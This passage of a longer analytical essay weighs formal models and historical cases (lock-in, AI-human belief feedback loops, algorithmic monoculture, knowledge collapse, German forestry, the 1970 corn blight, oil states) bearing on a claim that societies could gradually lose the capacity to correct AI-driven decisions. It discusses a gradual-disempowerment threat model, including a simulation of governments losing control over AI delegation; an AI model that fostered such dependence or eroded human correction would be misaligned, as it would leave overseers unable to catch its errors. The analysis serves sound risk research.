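Mistakes are also harder to notice in politics. A company can judge its decisions by prices and profits, but a government pursues many goals that are hard to measure, and its policies may take years to show their effects. Failing public bodies rarely lose their customers to a competitor. Even if politicians recognise a mistake, they must bear the burden of correcting it now, while their successors may get the benefits. The invented council's decision to renew its contract fits this pattern.

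Unlike markets, governments can order everyone to change at once. Pierson mentions Britain's move to metric units, but considers it a modest example because switching costs were fairly low. Britain's coal wagons are a stronger one. According to Puffert, replacing the small, outdated wagons that carried coal by rail, along with related equipment, would have cut railway operating costs by about 56 per cent. Regulations protected the collieries and others that owned the wagons, and no railway could save much until most of the wagons were gone. The wagons were replaced only after the Second World War, when the state nationalised both the railways and the mines.

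### How well the adoption model fits AI

Some of Arthur's assumptions suit AI systems. A scorer can become more valuable as more offices use it. But lock-in requires these gains to keep growing until they outweigh an office's preference for the other product. If popularity could never add more than 5 units of value in the worked example, it could not outweigh a preference of 10, and both products would survive. A laboratory's own research can also improve a product regardless of how many offices buy it.

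Lock-in in this model also requires a long queue of buyers. In a country with 400 benefits offices, chance alone would almost never produce the necessary lead of 100. However, offices often buy together, which can save money but gives chance more influence. If regional governments each bought for ten offices at a time, a lead of ten purchases would be enough, and the average number of offices that buy before lock-in would fall from 10,000 to 1,000. Among 400 offices, the chance of lock-in would then be more than one in five.

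Arthur also assumes that nobody owns the competing technologies. Most AI products have owners, who can subsidise early customers as Liebowitz and Margolis suggest. Such subsidies protect buyers from lock-in better than they protect everyone else. A vendor with a more accurate fraud-scoring system can charge a city for catching more fraud, but the claimants who would keep their payments because of it are not the vendor's customers. A product that is better for claimants may therefore attract no investment.

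The assumption that buyers never switch fits AI least well. Arthur's buyers choose once and gain nothing from later improvements, whereas an office can rent software by the year and receive regular updates. AI that rewrites software could also make switching easier by converting an office's records and custom programs for a rival product. How often customers actually change vendors would have to be measured. Easy conversion could also reduce r, because a product's value depends less on its popularity if it works with everyone else's files. If r fell from 0.1 to 0.02, a product would need five times the lead to lock in the market.

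Cheaper switching would not fully solve the problem. Newcomers in Arthur's model have nothing to switch from, yet they still choose the leading option because others have. Easy conversion can also entrench a standard, as it did when typewriter manufacturers who could cheaply change their keyboards copied QWERTY. In the invented city, a new vendor might copy the old 0-to-100 score because caseworkers and auditors understand it. The council could then choose between suppliers, but it would still judge claims the same way.

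### One AI system and a thousand people

The model by Qiu and colleagues concerns beliefs rather than purchases. One AI system and N − 1 people try to estimate an unknown number, such as the rate of benefit fraud. Everyone keeps taking measurements, each with a random error. The people tell the AI system their estimates and how confident they are, and it combines these into one estimate and reports that back. The people never share their estimates with each other. Both sides discount what they hear using trust weights. The AI system multiplies each person's confidence by λ₁, and each person multiplies the AI system's confidence by λ₂.

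The trouble is that people treat the AI system's answer as independent evidence, although it already contains their own earlier estimates. They count the same evidence twice and report the result to the AI system, which combines it and sends it back again. Each round trip multiplies the repeated confidence by

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

because the AI system adds up contributions from N − 1 people. Qiu and colleagues prove a general version for any network of trust, in which the outcome depends on whether a number called the spectral radius is above or below 1. It measures how strongly the whole network amplifies beliefs at each step, and here it equals the square root of the product above.

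With 1,000 people and one AI system, N is 1,001. If λ₁ is 0.05 and λ₂ is 0.01, the product is 0.5. Each echo is then half as strong as the one before, and the total is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. People become about twice as confident as they should be, but their estimates still approach the truth. If people trust the AI system more and λ₂ rises to 0.03, the product is 1.5, and ten round trips multiply an early piece of evidence by about 58. New measurements add confidence much more slowly, so they soon have almost no effect and the early errors remain. Qiu and colleagues ran the equations 15 times with a product of 1.1, and every run settled on a false value. With a product of 0.9, the runs approached the truth.

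In this theorem, the group's final belief is "false" if it differs from the truth at all, so the error could be tiny. If 1,000 people make independent errors, the average of their first measurements will typically be off by only about a thirtieth of one person's error. A bias that everyone shared from the start would be much more dangerous, but the model assumes independent errors. The theorem as printed also refers to people's private beliefs, which average their own measurements and would reach the truth anyway. The proof concerns the beliefs people form after listening to the AI system, and the result makes sense only for those.

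The result depends heavily on the number of people, N, because with any fixed trust weights the product exceeds 1 once N is large enough. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows. If the AI system did the same and gave each of 1,000 people a weight of 0.001, the product would equal λ₂, and lock-in would require people to trust the AI system more than themselves.

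### The simulation and the missing forces

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with opinions written in ordinary language. They used 100 copies of GPT-4.1-Nano, a small language model, to play members of the public, and another copy to play an expert authority. The starting opinions came from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. They covered four topics, including whether population decline is good for future generations and whether the US judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg should have retired earlier. In each round, the authority read everyone's opinions and replied with a single opinion, and the simulated people updated their views. Another model scored each opinion from 0 to 1.

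Opinions on all four topics converged near one end of the scale, at about 0.1 or 0.9. On Ginsburg, the average rose from about 0.5 to about 0.9 over 200 rounds. The instructions help to explain this result. They described the authority as an expert, asked for opinions of fewer than ten words, and told the simulated people to take an unambiguous stance instead of calling the issue complex, as a real person could have done. The convergence is therefore more informative than how extreme the opinions became. The simulation also does not test whether a group would keep a false belief when facts contradict it, because the topics were largely matters of judgement and no new evidence arrived.

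Qiu and colleagues name two forces their model leaves out: AI abilities that do not come from human opinions, and people's efforts to check facts. They looked for the loop in real chat logs as well, but leave open how these forces would interact with it. The equations suggest that a steady supply of extra evidence would not be enough while the product stayed above 1, because the echoes would still grow faster. They also suggest that fact-checking would help more if it led people to trust the AI system less, or led the AI system to discount opinions it had helped to form.

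Lower trust could even undo the lock-in, because people in this model never stop taking their own measurements. If they ignored the AI system, they could return to their private estimates, which would have kept getting more accurate. The benefits office might not have that option, because few caseworkers remain to check claims independently, so a council that stopped trusting the scorer would have little else to consult.

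## Formal models of why diversity and slack help correction

Links 3 and 4 of the claim assume that a society with less diversity and less slack will notice and repair fewer of its mistakes. The simplest support for the part about diversity is an identity that holds for any set of guesses:

squared error of the group's average = average squared error of its members − variance of their guesses

The variance measures how widely the guesses spread around their own average. Suppose three caseworkers estimate how many fraudulent claims the city received last month, and the true number is 100. They guess 80, 110 and 125. Their squared errors are 400, 100 and 625, which average 375. The guesses average 105 and have a variance of 350, so the squared error of the group's average is 375 − 350 = 25. The group misses by only 5 because mistakes on opposite sides of the truth partly cancel.

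Now all three consult an AI system that estimates 115, and each moves halfway towards it. Their guesses become 97.5, 112.5 and 120. The average individual error halves to 187.5, but the variance falls even more, to 87.5, so the group's error rises from 25 to 100. The AI system was closer to the truth than two of the three caseworkers, whose guesses improved. A director who checked each caseworker's accuracy separately would conclude that the system was helping.

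If the AI system had estimated 105, the group's own average, the guesses would have bunched just as tightly, but the group's error would have stayed at 25. Lost diversity therefore harms the group's estimate only when the shared pull is wrong. Even a wrong pull can help if it offsets the group's existing error, as an AI estimate of 90 would have here. But any of these pulls would have halved the gap between the highest and lowest guesses, and a wide gap often prompts somebody to check.

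### Learning before the differences disappear

An organisation can also lose useful differences among its members by teaching them too quickly. *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (March, 1991) models an organisation with a code, which is its shared set of beliefs about a number of yes-or-no facts. Members start with random beliefs. At each step, they replace some of their beliefs with the code's, while the code moves towards the majority view of the members who are more accurate than it is. Learning stops once everyone agrees with the code, even if the code is wrong.

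Suppose some caseworkers know that irregular pay is normal at harvest time, but the office manual treats it as a sign of fraud. If each of them has a 90 per cent chance of adopting the manual's view at each step, only one in 100 will still disagree after two steps. If the chance is 10 per cent, 81 in 100 will still disagree, which gives the office time to learn from them. March found that slower learning by members usually led to a more accurate organisational code. Mixing slow and fast learners also worked well, but the slow learners produced most of the improvement while the fast learners got most of the benefit. This gives each member a reason to learn quickly, even though the organisation needs some slow learners.

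Moderate staff turnover can help when members learn quickly, because newcomers bring beliefs that the code has not yet replaced. An office that stops hiring loses this source of correction. *A computational study explaining processes underlying phase transition* (2018) traces the advantage in March's model to slow learners, who preserve differences for longer, but it also finds that some simulated populations do better with more fast learners. March's model also assumes that the more accurate members can be identified. A real office can identify them only if somebody checks its decisions against the facts.

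### When everyone uses the same ranking

Sharing an algorithm can lower the quality of decisions even if the algorithm is more accurate than the people it replaces. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each hire one person from the same candidates. Each firm can use its own evaluator or an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate left. Welfare is the total value of the people they hire.

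The result requires two conditions:

- **Preference for the first position:** When two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the candidate at the top of either ranking is better, on average, than the candidate in second place on that ranking. The firm that hires second then gains from an independent ranking, because otherwise it may have to take the runner-up on a shared list.
- **Preference for weaker competition:** The firm that hires second does better, on average, if the other firm used a less accurate ranking, because better candidates are then more likely to remain.

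If both conditions hold, there is always an algorithm that is more accurate than the evaluators and that each firm will choose regardless of what the other does, even though the two firms would hire better people if both kept their evaluators.

For example, suppose two firms are hiring from three candidates worth 2, 1 and 0, and ranking errors follow the Mallows model, in which a ranking is less likely the more pairs of candidates it puts in the wrong order. Each firm's own evaluator ranks the best candidate first 57 per cent of the time, and the algorithm does so 60 per cent of the time. Either firm gains by switching to the algorithm. But when both switch, the chance that they both miss the best candidate rises from 11.6 to 12.4 per cent, and the total value of the people they hire falls by about 0.2 per cent.

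The paradox depends on the model's assumptions, however. If the algorithm put the best candidate first 61 per cent of the time, sharing it would produce better results than using separate evaluators. Among the specific cases Kleinberg and Raghavan calculate in which total value stays positive, the largest loss is about 4 per cent. Under another common model of ranking errors, sharing makes no difference, and in one case with 15 candidates a firm does better by using the same ranking as its rival.

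Later work bounds the loss. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a bound for a hiring market with shared advice and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, report a factor-of-two bound for matching markets, meaning that welfare cannot fall below half of the best achievable level. That bound still allows a loss of nearly half, which would be serious.

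Benefits offices don't compete for claimants, so the theorem does not show that a dozen offices would decide worse if they shared one scorer. It does help explain the value of an independent second opinion. If the office and the appeals tribunal each misjudge 10 per cent of claims, both will be wrong about one claim in 100 when their errors are independent, but one in ten when they rely on the same model and make identical mistakes. Real systems will usually fall between these cases, depending on how similar their errors are.

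### Knowledge that nobody replaces

*AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) models how rare knowledge, such as the harvest calendar, could disappear. It represents knowledge as a bell-shaped curve, with common ideas in the middle and rare ones at the ends. In each round, 25 people choose whether to learn by traditional methods, use a cheaper AI system, or learn nothing. Traditional methods can reach the whole curve, but the AI system leaves out everything more than 0.75 standard deviations from the middle, which is over two-fifths of the curve. The 100 most recent contributions make up public knowledge, and every ten rounds a new generation assumes that the knowledge it inherits is the full range.

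Peterson measures the distance between public knowledge and the truth on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (no overlap). The distance is 0.09 when AI offers no saving, 0.22 when it is 20 per cent cheaper, and 0.40 when it is half the price. People can profit by supplying neglected knowledge, so the damage is smaller if they quickly learn how valuable it is. Without new generations, public knowledge still narrows, but the loss does not keep growing. If the AI system leaves out only ideas more than two standard deviations from the middle, there is very little harm. The result therefore depends heavily on Peterson's assumption about how much AI omits.

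*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models the effort that produces shared knowledge. A doctor, for example, needs to know about a disease in general and about the particular patient. Studying a case produces both kinds of knowledge, but the doctor is rewarded for treating the patient, and other doctors get most of the benefit of any general lesson. If an AI agent gives good advice about each patient, doctors study less and produce fewer general lessons. General knowledge also goes out of date, so people must keep replacing it.

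Whether this becomes a trap depends on how strongly effort responds to its reward. When very little general knowledge is left and it halves, maintaining it takes a quarter as much effort, but effort also becomes less rewarding. If the elasticity of effort is 6, meaning that a 1 per cent fall in the reward reduces effort by about 6 per cent, effort falls to an eighth, which is too little, so knowledge keeps shrinking towards zero. If the elasticity is 2, effort falls only by half and knowledge recovers.

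If the elasticity is above 4, a society that starts with too little knowledge loses what it has, and sufficiently accurate AI causes collapse from any starting point. If it is below 4, more accurate AI still reduces general knowledge, and beyond a certain accuracy it can leave people worse off, but knowledge does not collapse. Better ways of pooling what people learn help in both cases.

*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) objects that nobody has measured this elasticity for the model. An elasticity above 4 would mean that a 10 per cent fall in the reward reduced effort by more than a third. Acemoglu and colleagues expect effort to respond less where institutions require a minimum level, as medical training does. The paper also argues that the main model's assumption that AI cannot create general knowledge no longer fits what AI can do. An extension of the model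 allows AI to generate some knowledge, and a collapse then leaves some knowledge in place.

Another critique, *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, points out that the model has no overlapping generations and argues that adding them would change its main results about stability. In the benefits office, for example, an experienced caseworker could teach new staff who had little reason to study for themselves. The model also assumes that everyone is identical, so collapse can occur in it without any loss of diversity.

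*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares one AI system for everyone with several local ones. In the model, each person starts with an estimate and then repeatedly averages what they hear from others, including the AI system, which learns from people's current beliefs. If the system retrains quickly, it absorbs beliefs that it has just influenced, and almost no weighting of its training data improves learning in every plausible social network. Slower retraining makes such an improvement possible.

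Local systems that specialise in different topics improve learning in all the cases modelled, because an error about one topic does not spread to the others. Replacing them with a single global system makes learning worse on at least one topic, though it could improve learning on others. This is a formal argument for institutional variety, but the model leaves out new evidence, an important source of correction. People in the model receive no new evidence after making their first estimates, whereas a benefits office sees new claims every week.

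### What slack adds

People also need time and skill to use that evidence. In Rogers' paradox, named after the anthropologist Alan Rogers, copying may leave a population no better off even though it takes less effort than learning firsthand, because people copy until outdated information cancels the benefit. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes a simulation by Collins and colleagues that adds an AI system trained on the population's average. The paradox persisted unless people could override the AI system and learn for themselves after a copied answer failed.

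In their 1963 book *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm*, Richard Cyert and James March described slack as resources beyond what an organisation must pay to keep its members cooperating. Slack accumulates in good years and cushions the organisation in bad ones. It also pays for experiments that the organisation could not justify when money is short.

Suppose the benefits office can review 1,000 claims a week and receives 900, which leaves a cushion of 100. If a software fault creates 6,000 extra reviews, the office can clear them in 60 weeks. If the council had cut capacity to 920 a week, the cushion would be only 20, and clearing them would take 300 weeks, or nearly six years. An 8 per cent cut in capacity therefore makes recovery take five times as long, although the office would have seemed to cope well before the fault.

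The office also needs requisite variety, which Chin and colleagues consider necessary for control. The cybernetician W. Ross Ashby, who coined the term, showed that if no response produces the same result for two different problems, the number of different results is at least the number of problems divided by the number of responses. An office with 12 kinds of problem and only three responses will therefore produce at least four different results, even though it wants only one, a correct payment. Buying more copies of the same scorer would not lower that minimum, because the copies add no new responses.

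### A simulation of shrinking government capacity

Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, tries to estimate how quickly governments could lose the ability to correct AI decisions. Policy myopia means attending to visible crises at the expense of less visible long-term risks. In the simulation, it leads governments to delegate more decisions to AI and to neglect their own skills. Capacity changes each year as follows:

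next year's capacity = this year's capacity × (1 − 0.08 × share of decisions delegated − 0.09 if the capacity goes unused)

A government that delegated everything and left its capacity unused would lose 17 per cent of that capacity a year, or half in less than four years. Sahoo reports that capacity passes a point of no return after 15 to 20 years at these rates, after 8 to 12 years at higher rates, and after 40 to 50 years at lower ones.

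Sahoo presents the same endpoint in all three scenarios as evidence of robustness, but the equation makes that endpoint almost inevitable. The equation includes losses but no rebuilding, so any steady loss eventually takes capacity below any threshold. If the government also regained 10 per cent of its missing capacity each year, capacity would level off at 37 per cent of its original level. The equation also cannot produce the recovery that Sahoo reports for the most ambitious reforms.

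The dates depend on rates taken from studies of outsourcing, privatisation and skill loss. Sahoo cites a loss from disuse of 10 to 20 per cent a month, but converts this to 8 to 12 per cent a year in one passage and 60 to 95 per cent in another. Compounding the monthly figures gives 72 to 93 per cent a year. Even at 72 per cent, the main estimate of 15 to 20 years would fall to about two years under full delegation.

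Several citations also look unsuitable. The source for the monthly loss of complex skills is an article titled *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory*. An estimate of how much capacity Britain's prison service lost through privatisation comes from a 1989 book, published three years before the country's first modern private prison opened.

To check the simulation against history, Sahoo reports that US federal spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024. The paper describes the 2007 figure as about 86 per cent of all federal spending, but total spending that year was about $2.7 trillion, which makes the share about 6 per cent. The simulation therefore gives no reliable date for a loss of control, but its equation illustrates how small annual losses of skill add up if nobody rebuilds them.

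### When slack is waste and uniformity is better

Slack has diminishing returns. In the backlog example, raising weekly capacity from 920 to 1,000 reviews shortens the recovery by 240 weeks, but raising it from 1,000 to 1,080 saves only another 27. Staff may also waste their spare time, and the money that paid for it could have gone to claimants. In a 1996 study of departments in two multinational companies, Nitin Nohria and Ranjay Gulati found that innovation increased with slack up to a point and then declined.

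Diversity can also prevent a group from acting. The error identity applies to numbers that can be averaged, but a council often has to choose between options. Suppose three councillors must decide whether to keep the scorer, change vendor or hire caseworkers. The first ranks the options in that order. The second prefers changing vendor, then hiring, then keeping the scorer. The third prefers hiring, then keeping the scorer, then changing vendor. Two of the three prefer keeping the scorer to changing vendor, two prefer changing vendor to hiring, and two prefer hiring to keeping the scorer. Every option loses a majority vote to another, so the councillors may leave the scorer in place because they cannot agree on a replacement.

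Critics also dispute a broader theorem about diversity, published by Lu Hong and Scott Page in 2004, in which a large random group of problem-solvers outperforms a group made up of the best individuals. The mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in 2014 that the theorem is trivial and does not support the claims people make about real teams. It assumes that whenever an answer can be improved, some available problem-solver can improve it. Its group of "best" individuals consists of copies of one person, who sometimes gets stuck. This criticism does not affect the error identity, which is simple arithmetic. However, the identity concerns differences between guesses and does not guarantee that people from different backgrounds will guess differently.

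Uniformity is better when the shared method is much more accurate than the alternatives, or when things have to fit together, as with railway track. It can also be fairer, since two families with identical claims should not receive different payments just because they had different caseworkers. Shared conventions can make writing clearer, although Thejaswi and colleagues show that writers may conform too much if each ignores how their distinctive style benefits others. A benefits system could apply the same payment rules everywhere and still have a few caseworkers reassess a random sample of claims using their own methods.

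## Historical cases of entrenchment and reversal

In a formal model, the modeller chooses how hard it is to leave a bad arrangement, but history gives some idea of what people have done when a uniform or powerful system began to fail. Four comparisons are relevant to parts of the causal chain: the long political division of Europe, German forestry, the 1970 disease outbreak in American corn, and governments that depend on oil revenue.

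### Divided Europe and unified China

After the western Roman empire fell in the fifth century, nobody ruled most of Europe for long, whereas successive dynasties reunited China. The historian Walter Scheidel argues in *Escape from Rome* (2019) that Europe's later economic growth depended on this failure to rebuild an empire, because rival states could try different policies and copy the ones that worked. In the 1430s, China's Ming court ended its great expeditions to the Indian Ocean, and there was no other Chinese government to continue them. Half a century later, the king of Portugal rejected Columbus's plan, and Columbus took it to Spain.

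The economic historian Joel Mokyr applies the argument to ideas in *A Culture of Growth* (2016). European rulers and churches often tried to silence thinkers, but a thinker in trouble could move abroad or send a manuscript there. The Inquisition banned Galileo's work, so a Dutch firm printed his last major book in Leiden in 1638. Institutional variety (link 3) helped with correction (link 4) because someone with separate authority could allow what the Inquisition had banned.

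Political division alone does not explain why Europe pulled ahead. Europe had many rival states for roughly a thousand years before it did, and India went through long periods of division without industrialising. Mokyr argues that Europe also had a shared scholarly world, whose members wrote to one another across borders and checked one another's claims. Similarly, a dozen benefits offices, each using a different method, would learn little from one another unless they published results that people could compare.

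Europe's political division was also violent. The Thirty Years' War of 1618 to 1648 killed perhaps a fifth of the people in the German lands. *Unified China and Divided Europe* (Ko, Koyama and Sng, 2018) argues that unified, centralised rule gave China lower taxes and faster population growth in peacetime, but left it more exposed to occasional disasters.

Historians disagree about how much competition between states explains Europe's economic lead over China. In *The Great Divergence* (2000), Kenneth Pomeranz argues that the richest parts of China were about as prosperous as the richest parts of Europe until well into the eighteenth century, and he attributes much of Europe's later lead to conveniently located coal and to colonies in the Americas. If he is right, centuries of competition between states had produced only a modest economic advantage by then.

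The comparison with AI is weakest where it relies on competition to correct mistakes. A king who kept outdated cannon could lose his throne to a neighbour, so European states had a strong reason to correct military mistakes, but much less reason to end a cruelty that gave no rival an advantage. A city whose software wrongly suspends benefits likewise loses nothing to other cities, and may even have bought the software because it was competing to cut costs. Europe's history therefore supports keeping several independent authorities, but gives little reason to expect competition alone to protect benefit claimants.

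### German forests

James Scott opens *Seeing Like a State* (1998) with the forests of eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony, which officials valued mainly for the revenue from timber. Foresters learned to estimate the wood in a standard tree, cleared mixed woodland and planted single species, often Norway spruce, in straight rows. The first generation of trees grew very well, benefiting from soil that the old mixed forest had enriched. Problems became obvious only in the second generation, about a century after the change. Scott quotes a German forester's estimate that two or three generations of pure spruce reduced production by 20 to 30 per cent.

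This illustrates how an early gain can use up something that nobody measures. The benefits office might follow a similar sequence, since its 45 remaining caseworkers learned their skills when the office had 120. The software could appear to work well with few staff for as long as those caseworkers stayed.

Forest historians argue that some foresters did see the danger. According to Jönsson (2024), in *Historical perspectives on forestry science and monocultures*, accounts like Scott's concentrate on the foresters who favoured simplification, but others were already warning about disease and poor soil in German plantations in the 1880s. Jönsson's main example is Henrik Hesselman, who directed Sweden's Institute of Experimental Forestry. Hesselman also wanted to maximise timber yields, but he thought mixed forests were often the rational way to do it, partly because beech leaves fertilised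 the soil under conifers. In 1922 he called plantations of pure fir on old beech land "abominations". He wanted methods to suit each site, so he still recommended clear-cutting in northern Sweden, where he believed the soil needed direct sunlight.

The German forestry model also changed as it spread. In *Empires of Forestry*, Vandergeest and Peluso found that foresters in Southeast Asia compromised with local ecology, economics and politics, which produced hybrid practices. An official method can therefore look more uniform on paper than it is in practice.

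German foresters returned to monoculture despite early warnings. After the Second World War, the Allies demanded timber from a ruined Germany as reparations. Foresters responded by planting fast-growing spruce and pine where beech and oak would have grown naturally, as Organikos' *The New Forestry In Germany* (2022) recounts. Experts had known about the problem for decades, but other people's needs mattered too, and in 1946 the need for quick timber outweighed the health of the soil decades later. The case is thus better evidence for link 5 than for the part of link 4 about noticing errors.

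Scott's account makes the monocultures' loss of growth seem clearer than it is. *Forest stand growth dynamics in Central Europe have accelerated since 1870* (Pretzsch, Biber and colleagues, 2014) analysed 36 spruce and 22 beech plots, each of a single species and age, which foresters had measured since the 1870s. At the same age, spruce plots added 10 per cent more wood by volume per year in 2000 than in 1960, and beech plots added 30 per cent more. The paper attributes this mainly to warmer weather and longer growing seasons, and partly to nitrogen in the air, so better conditions could have hidden some damage to the soil. It also excludes plots damaged by storms or bark beetles, which makes the data unsuitable for judging the risk of sudden collapse. *A First Assessment of Canopy Cover Loss in Germany's Forests after the 2018–2020 Drought Years* (Thonfeld, Gessner, Holzwarth and colleagues,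 2022) uses satellite images to show that this risk is real, as Germany lost about 501,000 hectares of tree cover, mostly conifers, in a little over three years.

Even the measured gain was partly misleading, because volume alone overstated the improvement. Pretzsch, Biber and colleagues (2018), in *Wood density reduced while wood volume growth accelerated in Central European forests*, found that the wood had become less dense while its volume grew faster.

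Forestry is a poor guide to how quickly AI systems change, because a spruce plantation takes decades to mature, while a vendor can replace a fraud-scoring system overnight. A claimant whose benefits are wrongly suspended also knows within days that something has gone wrong. Any long delay at the benefits office would come from skilled staff gradually retiring or from managers ignoring complaints.

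### The corn blight of 1970

To produce hybrid corn, seed companies cross two inbred lines. They have to stop one line from pollinating itself, which once meant paying people to pull off its tassels, the male flowers, by hand. In the 1960s, companies avoided this work by using a trait called Texas male-sterile cytoplasm, which prevents a plant from producing working pollen. Cytoplasm is the part of a cell outside the nucleus, and corn plants inherit it from the mother, so the trait passed into the seed that farmers bought.

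Bauer estimates in *The Corn Blight Problem* that 85 to 90 per cent of American corn carried Texas male-sterile cytoplasm by 1970. Few farmers would have known, because the seed was sold under many brands. *Hybrid Seeds in History and Historiography* quotes the activist Pat Mooney's complaint that the brand names disguised "the fundamental genetic uniformity". Offices that buy from three vendors without knowing that all three depend on the same AI model would be in much the same position.

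A new strain of the southern corn leaf blight fungus was especially harmful to plants with the trait. It spread through Florida and its neighbours from late February and reached Minnesota and Ontario by late August. The average US yield fell 16 per cent, from 85.9 bushels an acre in 1969 to 72.4 in 1970, according to the US Department of Agriculture's *Corn, sorghum, barley, and oats* (2013).

Some of that loss may have had other causes. Bauer says that severe drought contributed in some areas, although the Agricultural Biodiversity Weblog's *Blight is right* (2012) maintains that the weather was fine and blames genetic uniformity. Shike's *When the Corn Died* puts the loss at a quarter of the crop. Some states may have lost that much, but the national figures do not support it. The Weblog's *mapping the 1970 corn blight* (2012) puts production about 15 per cent below the trend of the previous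 two decades and doubts that this was exceptional for a bad year. Official figures support that doubt, since yields fell by a larger percentage in seven later years up to 2012, including by 29 per cent in the drought of 1988.

Yields recovered quickly. The average reached 88.1 bushels in 1971, already above the level before the blight, and 97.0 in 1972. Researchers had identified the cause while the disease was still spreading, and the remedy was to go back to the old kind of seed. That was possible because seed companies had not converted all their seed. Pioneer, for example, had a new hybrid without the trait, and it stood out so clearly on one Indiana farm in 1970 that other farmers drove there to see it.

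These leftovers served as a reserve, though they had looked like an unnecessary expense while the trait worked, since producing seed without it required hand labour. Shike reports that the industry had enough resistant or partly resistant seed to plant about half the 1971 crop. Companies grew more seed over the winter, sold new hybrids without the usual lengthy tests and hired teenagers to pull tassels. North Dakota State University's *Maternal Inheritance and Maternal Effects* adds that the new hybrids did not perform as well as the old ones, so farmers gave up some yield for safety.

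Safer seed for half the crop was not enough to guarantee a good harvest. TIME's *The Farm Plague* warned that the blight could destroy as much as 50 per cent of the 1971 crop, and reported that salesmen were already bootlegging resistant seed at high prices. Farmers in the worst-hit areas planted more resistant seed than farmers elsewhere, which helped. But Bauer thinks the disease stayed mild mainly because of the weather, as a cool, dry spell from mid-July to mid-August slowed the fungus. Even so, more than half the acreage in the Corn Belt had slight or mild infection in late August. The country would have depended much more on its reserves if that summer had been hot and wet.

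Some people had seen the danger earlier. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Texas male-sterile cytoplasm Corn* (2025), the plant pathologist Gayle Worf recalls that in 1968 he and a colleague found another fungus attacking plants with the trait. When he advised seed producers to return to normal seed on vulnerable sites, a man stood up and demanded, "Young man, do you know what you are saying?" Worf later learned that the man was the industry's chief distributor of inbred seed. The Illinois scientist Art Hooker noticed the new blight in the autumn of 1969, but companies had already harvested the seed for the following spring.

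Researchers still disagree about whom to blame. In *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic*, Balint-Kurti and Pataky (2024) reject the usual story that breeders blundered. They call the epidemic an unlucky result of a useful technology and praise public scientists for ending it. The sociologist Jack Kloppenburg argued that public research had become so subordinate to private business that it had helped to endanger the crop. *Breeding confusion* describes the background to his argument. Seed companies grew rich from hybrids, then successfully opposed the release of new varieties by public programmes, calling it unfair competition. This resembles link 2, since the gains from a technology gave its sellers the means to weaken an alternative. Kloppenburg's criticism concerns how the crop became vulnerable, so it can be correct even if public scientists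 deserve praise for ending the epidemic.

The case is encouraging about reversal, but it had advantages that a benefits office would lack. Blight was visible on the leaves. The farmers who lost money were also the customers who could demand different seed, and they already bought new hybrid seed every year. One corn plant can also produce hundreds of seeds in a season, so a small reserve grows quickly, whereas an office with ten experienced caseworkers could not have several hundred by the following summer.

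### States that live on oil

Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states as a warning about governments that might one day live on AI profits. Much of the evidence comes from the political scientist Michael Ross. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), he compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that greater reliance on oil exports was associated with less democracy, even after he controlled for income. To explain this, he suggested that a government with oil money can tax people lightly and spend generously, which gives them less reason to demand a say in how they are ruled, and that it can afford a larger security force. Oil wealth may also fail to bring the education and specialised work that help people organise. In *The Oil Curse* (2012), Ross calculated that oil states were about 50 per cent more likely than others to have autocratic rulers.

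This comparison does not rule out the possibility that weak institutions cause both oil dependence and dictatorship, since a country with weak institutions may attract little other industry and so depend on oil. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tried to avoid this problem in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) by following individual countries over time, using data that went back as far as 1800. They found that countries did not generally become more autocratic as they came to rely more on oil and minerals, and some of their results suggested that countries became less autocratic.

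Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen re-examined the same data in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) and found that oil hindered democracy only from about the 1970s, when many governments took control of oil industries that foreign companies had run. If this is right, who collects the oil money matters more than whether a country has oil. Earlier institutions probably matter too, since Norway was an established democracy when it struck oil in 1969 and has remained one.

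The oil evidence is relevant to link 2 of the gradual lock-in claim at the scale of a whole country. It moderately supports the idea that rulers with an independent income can resist their citizens more easily, though Haber and Menaldo's results make it unsafe to assume the effect always holds. AI income also differs from oil income in that it goes first to private companies, most of them in a few countries, and a government has to tax them before it can spend the money. These companies can avoid some of that tax by moving profits abroad, which the owner of an oilfield cannot do with the oilfield itself.

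Oil adds to a government's revenue without replacing the work of teachers or clerks, whereas AI might earn its profits partly by replacing such work. People who have just lost their jobs have a stronger reason to protest than people who receive cheap petrol and pay no income tax. Governments in rich countries still raise roughly half their tax revenue from personal income taxes and social security contributions, so for now they need people in work.

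### What has ended past regimes

Even well-funded rulers eventually lose power. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, writing for Forethought, list four things that have ended past regimes or changed their values: foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, technological and social change, and internal rebellion. They discuss sovereign states, but the list is also a useful check on link 5, because a government that changes course can force its benefits offices to change.

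Foreign intervention includes invasion, which ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years, and influence by example. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system partly because people in freer countries were obviously richer and happier. Present AI does little to change the threat of invasion, since attackers and defenders can both use it. It could strengthen or weaken influence by example. Machine translation helps people learn how other countries do things, but there will be less to learn if countries come to rely on the same few models.

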